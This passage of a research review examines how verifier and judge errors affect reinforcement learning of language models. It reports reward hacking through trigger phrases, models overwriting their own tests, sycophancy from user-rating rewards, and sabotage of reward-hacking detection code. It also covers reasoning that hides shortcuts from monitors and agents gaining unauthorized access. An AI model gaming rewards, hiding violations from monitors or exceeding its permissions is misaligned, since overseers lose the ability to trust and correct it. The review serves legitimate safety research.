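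The April version concluded from these runs that developers should worry more about false positives than false negatives. The revised version drops this advice because each judge scored only the answers of the model it was training, so the comparison can't separate the judge's errors from the quality of those answers. It adds an experiment that varied the two error rates separately, but this couldn't settle the question either. For each group of answers, one random draw determined whether the verifier rejected every right answer, and another determined whether it accepted every wrong one. If only one of these happened, all the answers in the group got the same score. Swapping the two error rates therefore left the training signal almost unchanged, as the revised version acknowledges.

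### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Some kinds of answer are more likely than others to fool an AI judge. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so a model can do nothing to attract more of them. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a particular word, and a model can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

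The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps with various errors planted in the verifier, then tested on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
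| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The four outcomes describe how true accuracy changes during training:

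- **Ideal:** it rises as it would with a perfect verifier.
- **Delay:** it rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level.
- **Plateau:** it rises and then levels off well below the ideal.
- **Collapse:** it eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

When the verifier rejected half of the right answers, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the ideal. The experiment was too short to show whether it would recover, so these errors may have caused more than a delay.

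The plateaus occur because the false-positive rate changes as the model learns. When the verifier accepted near misses, this rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then passed, so J was close to zero and the reward did little to make the model more precise.

Some systematic errors are hard to trigger. When the verifier accepted wrong answers of a certain length, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The effect was worse when that length was close to what the model would have produced anyway.

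### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then worked through the sum mostly correctly, but when it was "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. For the sum above, a model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They compute each answer's advantage using the perfect verifier, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive average means those answers tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same questions.

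Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question. Ten contain the trigger, and one of those is right. Of the other 90, 45 are right. Overall accuracy is 46%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the conditional advantage is (0.10 − 0.46)/0.5, or about −0.7.

The faulty verifier accepts every right answer and nine of the 54 wrong ones. J is therefore 0.83, which would guarantee improvement if the errors were random. But answers with the trigger always pass, while the others pass half the time, so training makes the trigger more common. If the model ends up using the trigger in every answer and those answers are still right only 10% of the time, accuracy falls from 46% to 10%.

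To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5–15% of answers before training. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
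| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, because the model learned them along with correct arithmetic. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", which came from the prompt, the model repeated the prompt over and over instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could learn to exploit them.

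The harm from a planted error also depends on the starting model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word did not harm it. It did much worse than the base models when the trigger was "Certainly", and it usually collapsed when the verifier accepted near misses.

### Why fewer errors can do more harm

Qwen ended at 82.2% when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but at 0.6% with one that accepted the few wrong answers containing "python". The random verifier made far more errors at the start.

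Egashira and colleagues made a closer comparison using the near-miss verifier. They removed half of its errors, so that it accepted near misses only above the true answer or only below it. Both changes lowered the final accuracy, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model's answers vary by a few units around the number it aims for. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, no other target gets more answers accepted than 100 does. If it accepts only 100 to 110, about half the answers from a model that aims for 100 will be rejected as too low. Aiming for 105 gets more answers accepted, so training teaches the model to overestimate.

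A verifier that rejects almost all correct answers at first may do little lasting harm. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which initially included almost all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

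Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers unreliable. When the trigger "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100, and ended below the ideal. When the trigger worked half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned only slightly more slowly.

The likely reason is that a made-up answer then passes only 80% or 50% of the time, while a right answer always passes. Cheating with the 80% trigger raises the pass rate of a model that gets 20% of sums right but lowers it for one that gets 90% right. On a task where honest accuracy never rose above 50%, even the 50% trigger would remain worth using.

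### What a rising reward can hide

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on exploitable false positives lowers true accuracy. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer. Let A be the share of answers it accepts, and H the share of accepted answers that are wrong. True accuracy is then A(1 − H), and it falls whenever

A × (rate of increase in H) > (1 − H) × (rate of increase in A).

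If the share of answers the verifier accepts rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but true accuracy drops from 45% to 42%. The drop can reinforce itself, because wrong answers have more influence on the next update as their share of the accepted answers grows.

The paper also proves that nobody can detect these errors from the training record alone, even with access to every answer, verdict and model parameter, because the record would look exactly the same if all the accepted answers were right. For the same reason, a KL penalty can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers. Developers need an independent check, such as an audit of a sample of accepted answers.

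In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the perfect verifier for one step in ten mostly turned plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

A developer may also be able to predict the type of damage by examining the verifier before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which facts mattered to each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. They planted seven kinds of flaw in the verifier and measured the *selection error* of each flawed version, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties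 as half.

One flawed verifier checked that an explanation cited enough facts but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Its selection error was 0.21. The model learned to pad its explanations, for example citing eight facts when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised true quality to 0.87.

Another verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Its selection error was 0.50, no better than a coin flip, yet true quality fell only to 0.71. The model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so in 137 of 150 steps all its answers tied and it learned nothing. Interpreting the selection error therefore also requires knowing whether the verifier overrates answers and how often it gives them all the same score. A verifier that confused a few related facts had a selection error of only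 0.03 and did no measurable harm. When Arunkumar and colleagues changed the models and training software, the same types of damage recurred, but the amount differed.

### Why studies seem to disagree

Some studies conclude that noisy rewards hardly matter, and others that they ruin training. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the noise and the training set-up.

The theory guarantees equal final accuracy only with unlimited training. A study that stops after a fixed number of steps will record slower learning as lower final accuracy.

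A KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, and a weaker reward signal counteracts it less. Rad and colleagues show that the model then settles at an intermediate accuracy. If a model starts out right half the time and the penalty would let a perfect verifier raise its accuracy to 93%, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 86% with the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, however long training lasts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) used both a fixed budget and a KL penalty, and random errors lowered its models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. It also left out the usual limit on the size of each update, which may account for part of the drop.

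**Repeated errors.** Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a question, so the errors tended to cancel out. With a wrong answer key, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts the same wrong one every time, so J is negative on that question even if it is positive on average. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong answer keys made a model 8–10% worse at mathematics than training on correct ones. They also found correct answers mixed into the supposedly all-wrong data for which earlier studies had reported almost no loss.

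**Unstable models.** *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although J was 0.4. The theory assumes small updates and treats each question separately, so it doesn't cover other ways training can fail. Noise may not be the only cause, since in Plesner and colleagues' runs the same model fell from a best score of 65.8% to 50.5% even with a perfect verifier.

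### What small models and toy triggers cannot show

The largest model in these three studies had 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues trained it for 250 steps and saw the same types of outcome as in the smaller models. This is some evidence that the pattern holds across sizes, but the amount of damage could easily change with the model's ability. The "Python" trigger caused a collapse because the models could not run code. A model with a working Python tool would probably answer more accurately when it wrote code, so the same trigger might cause a plateau or no harm.

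A more capable model could also exploit errors that were harmless with the small models. The small models found triggers by producing them by chance and being rewarded, so they didn't exploit an error that depended on a very rare phrase. A more capable model might work out how the verifier operates and try the phrase deliberately, but none of these experiments tested that.

The experiments with planted triggers also don't measure how common such errors are in real verifiers. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that the model already used fairly often, and most of their runs contained only one type of error. Natural errors may be harder for a model to learn to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for instance, a model collected rewards for wrong programs without learning to produce more of them. Each experiment scored models only on the task they had trained on, so it could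 not show whether a model that learns to fool one verifier becomes more likely to cheat on other tasks.

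## Training experiments with the natural flaws of tests, judges and reward models

Ordinary tests, judges and reward models also contain flaws that nobody planted. The effects of these flaws are harder to measure because nobody knows the true quality of every answer, so researchers compare the proxy with a more reliable measure, such as a larger model or a longer list of tests.

### Reward-model overoptimization

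*Overoptimization* happens when an optimizer keeps raising the proxy score after true quality has begun to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

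The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β means an earlier decline. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. A gain that peaks at N = 25 would therefore return to zero at about N = 23,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

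Larger proxy models had a smaller β. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising, so they mainly attribute its decline to answers that differ too much from the proxy's training data.

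The gold model stood in for people, so the experiment did not measure errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they caution that the formulas may not hold for more capable policies.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Optimizing an imperfect proxy can make the true reward rise and then fall, but Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Wahi summarizes, also describe steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

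### More data and fresher data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move if the reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their model, a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain no more than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 1 million raises the data limit by only about 38%.

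Like one of Marklund and colleagues' theorems, this one assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent. Real reward models generalize to new answers, but an experiment by Aouad and colleagues still found sharply diminishing returns. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained much smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and one based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Both fit far better than curves proportional to M or √M. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so it did not test the law in policy training.

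Another approach is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd × ln k to the gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.39βd, and four more would add only another 0.69βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small, 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the newest ones. The same gold model supplied every label and defined the true reward, so the experiment could not test whether human judgements would stay accurate.

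### Accurate judges that train worse models

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to compare short stories, then used the judges' verdicts to train story-writing models. Their gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of stories.

Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others answered immediately. On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak gold ratings. Further training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version produced a better policy.

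With a reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

The gold judge also gave immediate verdicts and came from the same model family, so it may have shared the immediate judges' preferences. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from policies trained with immediate judges 42 times, which is too close to an even split to settle the matter. High ratings also did not guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained with an immediate judge began with the same line when the policy was at its peak.

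Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of right ones on average, often because of formatting. Adding a small language model to recheck the rejected answers raised the trained policy's average benchmark score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

They then trained such a checking model specifically for this task. On answers that the rules had rejected, training raised the share of its approvals that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of right answers it recovered from 49% to 62%. However, the policy learned to exploit it, and the best benchmark score was only 55.6%. A checking model that classified answers directly, without generating reasoning, showed no sign of being exploited during training.

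### A leaky test suite

Tests for computer programs often accept wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, reports a July 2026 experiment on how this affects training. Zhang preregistered the hypotheses and thresholds for the main comparison.

The experiment had two arms, each with five runs that trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python tasks. The "leaky" arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The "hardened" arm replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 new tasks with the same kind of hardened tests, and repeated the experiment with small models from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

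For the main model, the leaky arm's training reward was 8.37 points higher than the hardened arm's, but its score on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper bound on the drop in new-task score was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. The upper bounds for the other two families were also within the margin.

The margin was generous, however, because training improved the scores on new tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in either arm. A loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled at least half of that gain, and even a loss of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of it.

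A small audit predicted on which tasks training would reward wrong programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks where the audit found such programs, 46% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because those tests have faults too. So Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives from the main model and found that 47.57% were wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest included correct programs that faulty tests had rejected and programs that had hit a time limit. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang identified more such cases. In the other two families, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%. This part of the study was exploratory.

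### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

Zhang distinguishes between *selection*, in which the tests reward errors the model was already making, and *learned exploitation*, in which training teaches the model to seek out the tests' weaknesses. Several findings point to selection:

- False positives made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the start of training as later, and this share did not grow in any family.
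- Zhang examined 11 cases in which a task kept paying for a characteristic wrong output. In nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'.
- The 55 genuinely wrong programs in the largest of these cases were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick.

A preregistered follow-up ran for 800 steps in two model families and again found no growth. But for the Llama model, it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

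The way GRPO compares answers helps explain this. Suppose a task asks for the second-largest number in a list, and none of its tests contains duplicate numbers. A program that mishandles duplicates will pass, as will a correct one. If both appear in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. Training can favour the error when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in only 12–14% of groups with at least one accepted program.

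When a model rarely solves a task honestly, it produces fewer correct programs to compete with those that exploit the error. The experiment covered only short tasks and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't show that leaky tests are safe for harder tasks or more capable models.

### When a policy finds a judge's weakness

Errors that work on many different questions can do far more damage. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi describe several collapses under learned judges:

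- Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with an AI judge until 94% of its outputs had become one short phrase that didn't answer the question.
- Li, Wu and Liu saw five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapse, most of them onto outputs containing no solution. The policy locked onto these within about 170 steps.
- Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a model designed to score reasoning steps as the reward for whole answers. A small policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%.

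A wrong program usually passes only the tests for its own task, but a judge can wrongly reward the same output on almost any question. That output has the greatest advantage over the policy's other answers on questions the policy usually gets wrong. Each reward makes the policy produce it more often, which leads to more rewards.

A judge's errors can also accumulate gradually. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions. An AI judge scored the answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question. At regular intervals, they counted how many criteria the judge had newly marked as satisfied, and how many of these a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

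With a weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The increase in medicine was similar for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Part of the rise may be less worrying, because if a policy has few real improvements left to make, errors will form a larger share of its new credits even at a constant error rate. But after step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its gains on a separate medical benchmark.

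The strong judge did not correct for a bad rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, so the trained model wrote longer and more complete answers that were less accurate and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting, and their panel consisted of AI models that may share blind spots with the judges.

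### How much the error rate matters

Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often an error occurs matters less than whether a policy can discover it and learn to trigger it. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can trigger may cause a plateau or collapse even if they are rare at first.

Whether a policy finds an error also depends on the policy. Khalifa and colleagues let eight models earn rewards by overwriting their own tests, and two learned to do it. When the researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained such cheating, two began cheating within 100 steps. Llama 3.1 8B cheated little or not at all even after seeing the examples. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted eight biases in a judge. The policy began exploiting six of them after 68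 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

The survey's conclusion is partly circular for natural errors. Gupta and Joshi count the leaky Python tests as errors that the policy couldn't exploit, but researchers knew this only after training had failed to increase those errors. The planted-error experiments are stronger evidence because researchers measured a trigger's frequency and its link with wrong answers before training, and those measurements helped predict the damage.

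The error rate still matters. In another study in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Errors that change during training

Most studies measure a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi collect evidence that the verifier's error rates change too. A verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

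That comparison used different models and no training. More direct evidence comes from systems that use a model's own majority answer as the answer key. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

Rule-based checkers may become less accurate for a different reason. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that these checkers rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more varied forms. Gupta and Joshi still consider drift during training a hypothesis for verifiers with a trusted answer key, since nobody has measured it directly.

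### Tested remedies

Researchers have tested most remedies against only one type of error. The main examples in the survey are:

| Remedy | Tested against | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the training update for known error rates | Random errors and formatting rejections | 1.2 to 2.8 points better with real rule-based checkers | Failed when wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes |
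| Recheck rejected answers with a second model | False rejections by rules | 2.3 to 2.8 points better | Studies rarely report the second model's false positives |
| Retrain the judge on outputs that fooled it | Judge errors found by the policy | Prevented all eight collapses | A new search found outputs that still passed 9–31% of the time |
| Repair the worst test suites | Leaky Python tests | Repairing 18 suites would remove about half of the false positives | Covers only the flaws that the audit finds |
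| Penalize internal activity associated with cheating | A model overwriting its tests | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | Requires access to the model's internals, and covers one exploit |

Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, and each used one task or a few models. No remedy has handled random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

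Developers can also try to stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues had their policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy absorbed the rubric, and in every main run it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judges' scores, by contrast, were still at or near their highest at the end of training. Because the gap depends on the rubric, it can't detect problems the rubric leaves out.

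The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

Relying on one model family is risky because some of its results may not reflect the reward. Random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse. The benchmark may have been in the Qwen model's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem, the model reconstructed the remaining text in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a Llama model.

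Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of verifiers for AI agents that carry out long tasks. The evidence on these verifiers comes from audits. In one audit, for 28.5% of the sampled software tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong program that passed the tests.

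## Reports from the training of deployed AI systems

AI companies train much larger models than the ones in these experiments, and they use rewards that combine tests, AI judges and user feedback. They publish little about individual training runs. Of the three cases this section describes in most detail, only the first involved a model that the public used.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday from early usage and user feedback, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

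OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Two changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as in this invented example. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher overall as long as the signals that favour agreement have less than a third of the weight. Two changes that each give such signals 20% of the weight would pass separate tests, but together they would bring the weight to 40%, and the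 flattering answer would score higher.

OpenAI's pre-release checks partly shared the new reward's flaw. Its trial with a small group of users relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, so users' taste for flattery could raise both the reward and the test result. Bastani and colleagues found a similar weakness in many published evaluations. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

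The update as a whole very probably caused the behaviour, which appeared with it, while the earlier version was more balanced. OpenAI calls its explanation of which changes were responsible an "early assessment". To confirm that explanation and find out how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, the company would need to train versions that each leave out one change, then measure sycophancy in all of them.

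### Wider effects of learning to cheat

In a November 2025 study of reward hacking, Anthropic researchers investigated whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also behaves worse elsewhere. They first trained a model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training process, and tested it on six measures of misaligned behaviour.

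Misalignment rose on all six tests at about the point where the model's successful cheating passed 2% of attempts. When one test asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

In this study's control run, which used the same environments but discouraged cheating, misalignment did not rise. Cheating alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, because when the model was told in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to disregard what people want in general, while a model that cheats with permission learns something narrower.

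The experiments with planted errors could not have detected this kind of damage, and a bound on the reward lost in training tasks doesn't limit it. However, Anthropic's researchers deliberately taught their model about cheating and chose environments where cheating could succeed. Their results show that the effect is possible in realistic training, but not how often it occurs when developers try to prevent it.

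### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to search this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

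*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of terms related to hacking. Over the same period, solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common.

Suppose that these features track the number of shortcuts, that one solution in ten took a shortcut at the start, and that honest solutions never mention one. Out of 1,000 solutions, the figures would be:

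| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Chance that a solution with clean reasoning took a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

A developer who counted hacking-related terms would have seen them fall by 61% while the model was taking more shortcuts. Reasoning that showed no sign of hacking also became weaker evidence that the model had done the work honestly.

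The monitor became less useful because it could penalize only the shortcuts that appeared in the model's reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by solving the task honestly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, which still earned the shortcut's reward. Training on a monitor's verdicts also gives the model repeated feedback, from which it can learn what a fixed monitor misses.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentives in such cases. An agent earns a reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Write h for the chance of success by honest work, v for the chance of success by breaking the rule, d for the chance of detection and c for the penalty, with a reward of 1 for success. Breaking the rule pays on average if

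v − d × c > h.

With v = 0.9, h = 0.3 and c = 0.9, breaking the rule has a higher average reward than honest work only if the monitor misses more than a third of violations. If the monitor catches 88.8% of them, the share of shortcuts that Google's model mentioned at the start of training, the average reward is about 0.10 for a violation and 0.3 for honest work. If it catches 63.6%, the share at the end of training, the average reward for a violation rises to about 0.33. So a penalty that is large enough at the start can become too small by the end, even if nobody changes it. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, h is zero, and breaking the rule has the higher average reward unless the monitor catches every violation.

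In a comparable Google run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the 26% rise in shortcut features. The figures also include only shortcuts that could be recognized from the solution alone, so they leave out any that looked like honest work.

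Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy preserves the reasoning as a separate check, but it doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

### Incidents with AI agents in 2026

In mid-June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers to a web-search task. Outside researchers made the incident public. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out, and that the company is working on a framework for deciding when to disclose such incidents.

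An OpenAI model later carried out an unauthorized cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its incidents partly to poor operational security, since a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. It also identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as faults in the models' behaviour. Both companies temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

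Baum argues that behaviour like the Hugging Face attack results from training that focuses on reward. Such incentives would explain why a model that can state a safety rule correctly still breaks it during a task, but an analysis of incentives can't show what caused a particular attack. OpenAI could test the explanation by giving the same task to versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, and to a version that was never rewarded in training for succeeding by breaking a rule. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often its public products would behave this way.

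### Does exploitation outgrow repair?

On one reading of this record, models exploit their rewards more as they become more capable, so no fixed reward will keep working. Baum expects further training to make agents better at evading their monitors. OpenAI's research points in a similar direction. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve the second. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

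To establish this reading, researchers would have to train models of increasing capability on the same flawed reward and count exploits with a check not used in training. Comparing released models is not enough, because they differ in training as well as capability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested exploited flawed task specifications in most of eight settings, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models, but this ranking can't separate the effect of training from that of capability. Mahmoud and colleagues got similar results with policies of different sizes, which is evidence against a simple link between size and exploitation, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

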